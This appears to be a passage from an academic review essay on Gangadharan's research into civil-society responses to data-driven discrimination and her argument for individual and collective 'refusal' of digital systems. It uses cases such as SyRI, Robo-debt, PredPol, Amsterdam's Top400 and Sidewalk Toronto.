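Digital rights groups were wary of collecting more data on anyone. An interviewee recalled a British plan to share government records with energy companies so the companies could find households that needed help with their bills. Anti-poverty and environmental groups supported the plan, and privacy groups opposed it.

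Some supporters of equality data had doubts too. One had warned people campaigning to have Roma included in ethnic monitoring, "Be careful what you wish for." The Swedish register makes this warning seem reasonable. Others said they would accept data collection if it was anonymous and people consented and chose their own ethnic category.

Gangadharan and Niklas count equality data as an example of decentering, since its supporters want numbers only as a means to equal treatment. But fairness researchers need the same numbers, because they can't properly test whether a welfare program treats Roma worse without some way of telling which applicants are Roma. According to Partnership on AI's *Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences*, an organisation that holds such data may become legally liable if it uncovers discrimination and has no plan to reduce it. This gives cautious companies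 a reason not to look for discrimination. On equality data, the anti-racism groups have more in common with the engineers than with the privacy campaigners, which complicates the article's division between those who centre technology and those who do not.

### How far the interviews support the argument

In the 2018 report, Gangadharan and Niklas attribute the groups' silence about algorithms largely to a shortage of skills and contacts. They recommend training, technical staff and regular meetings between digital rights and antidiscrimination groups, and suggest that funders support both kinds of group to work on automated discrimination. In the 2019 article, they interpret the same silence as a sign that many of these organisations already have a decentered approach and "see through" technology to the oppression behind it.

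Both readings have some truth, but the first fits the interviews better. Several interviewees said they did not understand the technology and wanted to learn. Someone who has examined a welfare algorithm and someone who has never heard of it might both tell an interviewer that austerity is the bigger problem, but only the first person has reached that view by assessing the algorithm.

The sample was also limited to professional organisations, with none from southern Europe. Gangadharan and Niklas doubt that southern groups would have answered very differently, because those groups also put affected people first. This is plausible but untested. Gangadharan and Niklas suggest that sampling professional groups may explain why hardly anyone mentioned misrepresentation, the third part of Fraser's theory, and social movements might well have said more about it. France was also missing, which matters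 for equality data because French law tightly restricts ethnic statistics.

The timing of the interviews matters even more. They were ending when the scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in elections, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had not yet taken effect. Most public debate on AI was still to come.

Even a perfect sample would have shown only what advocates were worried about. Advocates mostly learn of problems through complaints, and, as Niklas and Gangadharan point out, people often do not know that a program has made a decision about them. We should therefore expect few complaints about automated systems even if they do great harm. Yet the article concludes that discriminatory data mining and unfair machine learning are not the primary means by which discrimination "is or will be practiced". The interviews cannot establish that this is true now,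 and the rest of the claim is a forecast.

Events in the Netherlands soon showed the risk of relying on what advocates had noticed. One interviewee was already working on a case about automated detection of tax and welfare fraud, and suspected that the system used neighbourhood as a stand-in for ethnicity. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag possible fraud. The Netherlands Committee of Jurists for Human Rights, which had taken part in the study, was among the groups that brought the case. Soon afterwards the Dutch public learned how the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a risk model that took nationality into account. Both systems were running when Gangadharan and Niklas did their interviews.

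The Dutch scandal partly supports decentering, because harsh laws and suspicion of migrants caused much of the harm. But software let officials apply that suspicion to a whole population, which is hard to call a minor contribution. *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, an LSE summary of newer research from outside Gangadharan's department, says AI can change how governments define social problems as well as how they carry out policy. If so, technology sometimes helps produce the categories that Fraser's theory treats as coming from elsewhere.

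Fairness researchers have a good reply to the broader critique. In a general defence of algorithms from about the same time, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that using an algorithm forces people to specify what they want, which exposes trade-offs between values. They think algorithms can be "a positive force for equity" with the right safeguards. A caseworker who distrusts Roma can give a respectable reason for each refusal, and nobody can rerun the interview with a different applicant, whereas an investigator with access to a program can change one detail and run it again.

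The reply depends on that access. A consumer group in the study wanted a public authority with the power to audit algorithms, and another organisation relied mainly on freedom of information requests and occasional whistleblowers. Winning the right to inspect a government's software and changing a system whose purpose is to cut benefits are both political tasks. I think technical fairness is useful for detecting some kinds of discrimination but a poor guide to what should replace them.

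Some of the organisations have since taken up the subject. *Data racism*, by the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), one of the groups interviewed, criticises facial recognition for misidentifying people of colour and objects to predictive policing systems such as Britain's Gangs Matrix. It presents them as worsening the over-policing of minorities, which is close to what Gangadharan and Niklas recommended. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, written before Britain's AI summit in 2023, lists Liberty and Privacy International among its supporters. It complains that the summit excluded civil society, so misrepresentation was by then a grievance for at least two of the groups in the study. Neither document shows how much of these groups' work now concerns discrimination by AI.

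Gangadharan's main follow-up was the Justice, Equity and Technology project, which examines how data-driven technologies and infrastructure affect European civil society. LSE says the contrast between the two kinds of group inspired its Justice, Equity and Technology Table. Gangadharan does not appear to have made any dated public statement on AI policy between 2023 and 2026.

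## The argument for refusing digital systems

In the Our Data Bodies interviews, people in all three cities described how they avoided, corrected or fought the systems that held data on them. Gangadharan came to call this "refusal", meaning a deliberate decision, by a person or a group, not to use a digital system or be subject to one. Since 2019 she has argued that staying out of a system can be a political act and that people need a right to do it.

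### From universal access to refusal

In her TEDxLondon talk *Technologies of control and our right of refusal* (2019), Gangadharan recalls first connecting to the internet in 1992, in her college dormitory's computer room, and feeling excited and empowered. She spent years campaigning for universal access because she thought of the internet as something like air or water. Her companion essay, *Technologies of control* (2019), appeared on an LSE blog on 22 June with a link to the "recent" talk.

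Gangadharan dates her change of mind to 2011, which is probably a little early, since it came from her experience with the student whose arrest record came up in a computer class. She presented the incident as a matter of privacy in her 2015 article, but in the talk she treats it as a matter of control, because a search engine defined the woman before she could define herself. She adds that an arrest is not a conviction and that American police disproportionately target people of colour. An accurate arrest record can therefore reflect a biased decision by the police.

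In the companion essay, Gangadharan returns to the federal broadband programme she had once celebrated, which Congress funded through the recovery act that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, lenders had used online marketing and data brokers to find buyers for risky mortgages, mostly in Latino and African American areas. The government then responded by getting more poor people online, where companies could profile them. Gangadharan rightly calls this a "cruel irony", though profiling only helped lenders find borrowers and does not explain why they made such bad loans.

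She still supports internet access, telling her audience "And I still believe that" after comparing the internet to air and water. But she no longer assumes that connecting people is enough to make them better off. She asks what it would take for people to be "digitally included on our own terms", which have to include the option to refuse.

### Exclusion, non-use and collective refusal

A family that cannot afford broadband is excluded. The man in Gangadharan's earlier fieldwork who gave up on a Gmail account chose not to use it. Residents who campaign to stop the police from using facial recognition are refusing collectively, to change what happens to everyone. A survey of email use could easily put the family and the man in the same category, and it would not record the campaigners' refusal, since most of them probably have email.

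Gangadharan does not always distinguish refusing a system from resisting the institution that uses it. Her examples of refusal in the talk include people who leave social media, feed "noise" into systems to confuse them, or work hard to correct wrong data. Someone who corrects a credit file is challenging an institution but accepts that lenders will use the file. Calling all of these acts refusal makes refusal look more common than it is.

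Her fullest account of the argument is *Digital exclusion* (Gangadharan, 2020), a chapter in a book on democratic theory that the University of Chicago Press dates to 2021. She introduced it at an online launch, recorded in Data & Society's *Digital Technology and Democratic Theory*. The chapter starts from the claim that technology is part of a larger set of institutions, norms and hierarchies, and can worsen the problems marginalised groups already have. Public debate has always excluded some groups, so joining it through digital tools does not guarantee that they will be heard.

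She then borrows an idea from Nancy Fraser's early work on counterpublics, which are groups that gather apart from the wider public, work out their own concerns, and then voice them in the hope of gaining political power. Gangadharan thinks refusal can work the same way, because people who reject a system start to reimagine what technology should do in their lives. She concludes that digital exclusion is harmful in its usual forms, such as lack of access, lack of skills and exposure to surveillance, but is not always a deprivation, because people who exclude themselves together can demand better systems.

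The weak step in the argument is the claim that withdrawal gives a group power. Counterpublics matter politically because they eventually address the wider public, and staying out of a system gives a group no channel to the officials who run it. Gangadharan's dissertation had shown how easily officials could discount people who did speak up. A group that refuses therefore needs some other source of pressure, such as votes, lawsuits or disruption.

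The term "self-exclusion" also fits her best cases poorly. Nobody can opt out of a police camera on the street, and people who oppose one have to take part in politics by going to meetings, lobbying and voting.

### Detroit and Los Angeles

Most of the chapter's evidence comes from Detroit, where facial recognition became the main fight. Campaigners wanted a ban but won only restrictions. In September 2019 the civilian board that oversees the city's police approved the technology but barred its use on live video and limited it to violent crimes and home invasions. A year later the city council renewed the software contract. At the launch in early 2021, Gangadharan said she had been more optimistic when she began the chapter, and that the police and politicians had since pushed back hard. Detroit accepted tighter rules in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by a man whom officers had wrongly arrested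 after a false match.

Her companion essay gives a more successful example of refusal. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, one of the first partners of Our Data Bodies, began researching Operation LASER and PredPol when the news media reported on high-tech policing. Operation LASER was a Los Angeles police programme that used data to pick out likely offenders, and PredPol was software that predicted where crimes would happen. By 2016 the coalition's members were turning up every week to disrupt the Police Commission. They filed public records requests and sued when the city denied them. In 2018 they demanded an official audit. They also worked with academics who questioned the research behind PredPol and the conflicts of interest of those who produced it.

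In 2019 the police suspended LASER and paused PredPol. The Astraea Foundation also credits the coalition with ending "Chronic Offender Bulletins", which the police had used to track people in low-income communities of colour. The department dropped PredPol in 2020, citing cost. Budget pressure may have mattered, but the programmes would probably have lasted longer without the campaign. Gangadharan admits that some readers will see the coalition as a high standard, since few groups can keep up that kind of effort for years.

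### People who cannot refuse

A police department can stop using a program, but someone who needs housing cannot easily avoid the agency that allocates it. Gangadharan mentions Los Angeles's Coordinated Entry System, which helps decide which homeless people get housing. An applicant who protects her privacy by declining to answer its questions may miss out on a home. People who depend on benefits have even less choice than the new internet users in Gangadharan's earlier study, who had little choice about going online.

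James, Hynes and colleagues (2023), in *From access and transparency to refusal*, describe Australia's "Robo-debt" system as an extreme case. It averaged welfare recipients' incomes to calculate overpayments, often wrongly, and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. If they ignored the demand, the government could take the money from their income or send debt collectors. It took money even from people whose appeals were still under way. James and colleagues call the debts "impossible to refuse". The scheme went through several official inquiries before it was found unlawful.

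At the launch, an audience member asked Gangadharan who can refuse. She called the question "a really tough one" and agreed that nobody could homeschool a child in the pandemic without reliable broadband. She suggested learning from communities that have had little access or have deliberately shut some of it out. She also asked whether people actually have a right to refuse and what makes that right possible, which are good questions but do not help the applicant in Los Angeles.

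A better reply from James and colleagues is that people who must comply can still object and make the compulsion public, and others with more power can refuse on their behalf. They call the latter "second-hand refusal", a term from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. In Sweden, for example, strikes by workers led to the abandonment of a plan to automate decisions on social benefits, whereas claimants could hardly have gone on strike themselves. Still, James and colleagues had yet to find widespread collective refusal in welfare, the area they most wanted to change.

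Refusing takes work even where people can do it. *People's Practices in the Face of Data Power*, by Crooks, D'Ignazio and colleagues, includes a 2020 study by Ana Pop Stefanija in which 47 people kept diaries while trying to find out what information social media platforms had about them. They needed time and near-expert knowledge to request their data, open the files and complain. After months of correspondence, one participant wrote, "What could I have done: Refused?" The study was about social media, which is much easier to stop using than a benefits office.

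Policing leaves the least room for individual choice. Gangadharan discussed it with Patrick Williams, a British criminologist who studies racism in criminal justice. Kuntsman, Martin and Miyake (2024) led the conversation, *State Violence, Digital Harms and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, and published it in their book *Digital Disengagement* (print edition dated 2023). Williams said that technology had never been at the fore of 20 years of work on over-policing, until its spread into police work made it unavoidable. Putting over-policing ahead of technology in this way is close to what Gangadharan means by decentering technology.

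Kuntsman and colleagues write in the book's epilogue that the conversation is about disengagement as resistance to state power and its violence against racialised communities. The chapter's subtitle includes both refusal and "community self-defence". The second term seems to suit policing better, because a teenager cannot opt out of being policed and any protection has to come from other people.

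### When refusal leaves the system running

Gangadharan's talk ends by asking each listener, "What can you refuse?" This invites the objection that one person who quits a platform does not change it. She answers this better in her companion essay, where she writes that individuals already refuse technology every day, and that turning this into organised refusal "will take great effort".

A case from Amsterdam shows why individuals need that organisation. In the chapter by Crooks and colleagues, Fieke Jansen describes investigating the Top400, a city programme that intervenes for at least two years in the lives of young people it considers at risk of crime. Between 2016 and 2019, the city selected more than 300 of them with the help of two data models. One model picked out 125 who had been in contact with the police but had not been arrested or charged. The city advised its staff not to mention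 the algorithm when parents asked why their child was on the list.

Mothers could not refuse a model they had never heard of, and they feared reprisals if they spoke publicly. Jansen worked with a documentary filmmaker and a human rights lawyer to go through more than 2,000 pages of official documents. Their film was shown on national television and the families got some recognition, but the mayor rejected their claims.

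In *Technological refusal*, a talk for the University of Washington's Information School, Gangadharan (2021) extended the idea to people who build technology. Her main example was the protest by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Organised refusal by staff can change what their company does without stopping the system, as Google did not renew the contract but the Pentagon carried on with other companies.

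In the talk she also questioned, rightly, whether tech workers and marginalised communities are doing the same thing when they refuse. An engineer who refuses to work on a military project may lose a job but can probably find another, while a claimant who refuses a benefits system may be unable to pay the rent. At the book launch a few months earlier, she had worried that technology companies were co-opting refusal with talk of "participatory AI", and that this drew attention away from community campaigns. James and colleagues also see a danger that governments could tell anyone who dislikes a system to "just say no".

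### What refusal gives up

Refusing a harmful system can also mean losing something useful. Gangadharan and Niklas had already come across an example in Europe, though they did not discuss it as refusal. Roma who stay out of the Romanian census lose out when the government plans its budget.

Gangadharan replies that refusal is about choice, "so we can lead lives we value". She wants people to be able to reject "what's currently on offer", which leaves them free to accept something better. Karppi makes the same point in *For the Moment, I Am Not Scrolling*, quoting Kuntsman's complaint that people mistake work on refusal for a call "to live in the woods". This shows that refusal does not mean giving up technology, but it does not help anyone decide whether a particular system is worth refusing.

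Choice is also a weaker defence of collective refusal than of individual refusal, such as leaving social media, because a campaign that ends a policing programme ends it for the whole city, including residents who wanted it. Given the party divide in Turow and colleagues' survey, such residents probably exist even in poor neighbourhoods. Gangadharan does not say how a community should settle this disagreement.

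### Refusal compared with access and transparency

James and colleagues compare refusal with two more familiar responses to automated government. Supporters of access want to bring the benefits of technology to people who lack them, and supporters of transparency want officials to explain how a system works. In their view, both groups accept that the system should exist. New York's LinkNYC kiosks, for instance, promised free Wi-Fi to poorer neighbourhoods, but one critic argues that their real purpose was to collect and sell users' data, in which case more access would have meant more data collection.

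Their main example of refusal is Sidewalk Toronto, a plan by a sister company of Google to fill part of the city's waterfront with sensors. About 30 residents started a campaign against it, which grew to include more than 1,000 people and many organisations. Some worried about privacy and data ownership, but the campaigners also objected to a private company shaping public space, which no amount of disclosure would have resolved. The company withdrew in May 2020 and blamed the pandemic, so it is unclear how much the campaign influenced the decision.

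James and colleagues are right that an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot act on it, but they understate the value of transparency. The Los Angeles coalition sued for records and demanded an audit, and the Amsterdam investigators depended on official documents. Both groups needed to know what they were refusing. Disclosure rules look weak when they are the whole policy, but much stronger when an organised group is ready to use them.

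Citizen juries might connect the two. In these juries, a small group of the public, often chosen to represent wider society, hears experts and debates a policy. Arne Hintz, another contributor to the chapter by Crooks and colleagues, reports that British juries on data and AI discussed the subject in depth and produced thorough recommendations. But the juries usually had no power to decide, some organisers steered them towards accepting data use, and a cross-section of society may include few of the people a system affects most. Hintz places them at the "tokenism" level of Arnstein's ladder, which Gangadharan had applied to electronic town halls in 2011.

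A jury that could reject a system, with seats reserved for the people subject to it, would partly settle who gets to refuse on a city's behalf. James and colleagues might object, since they insist that refusal is "not about asking for permission". But a formal right may help a benefits claimant more than that principle does. Governments have been cutting the alternatives to digital services. A guaranteed appointment with a caseworker would let her avoid the website, though the caseworker would still have to enter her answers into the database.
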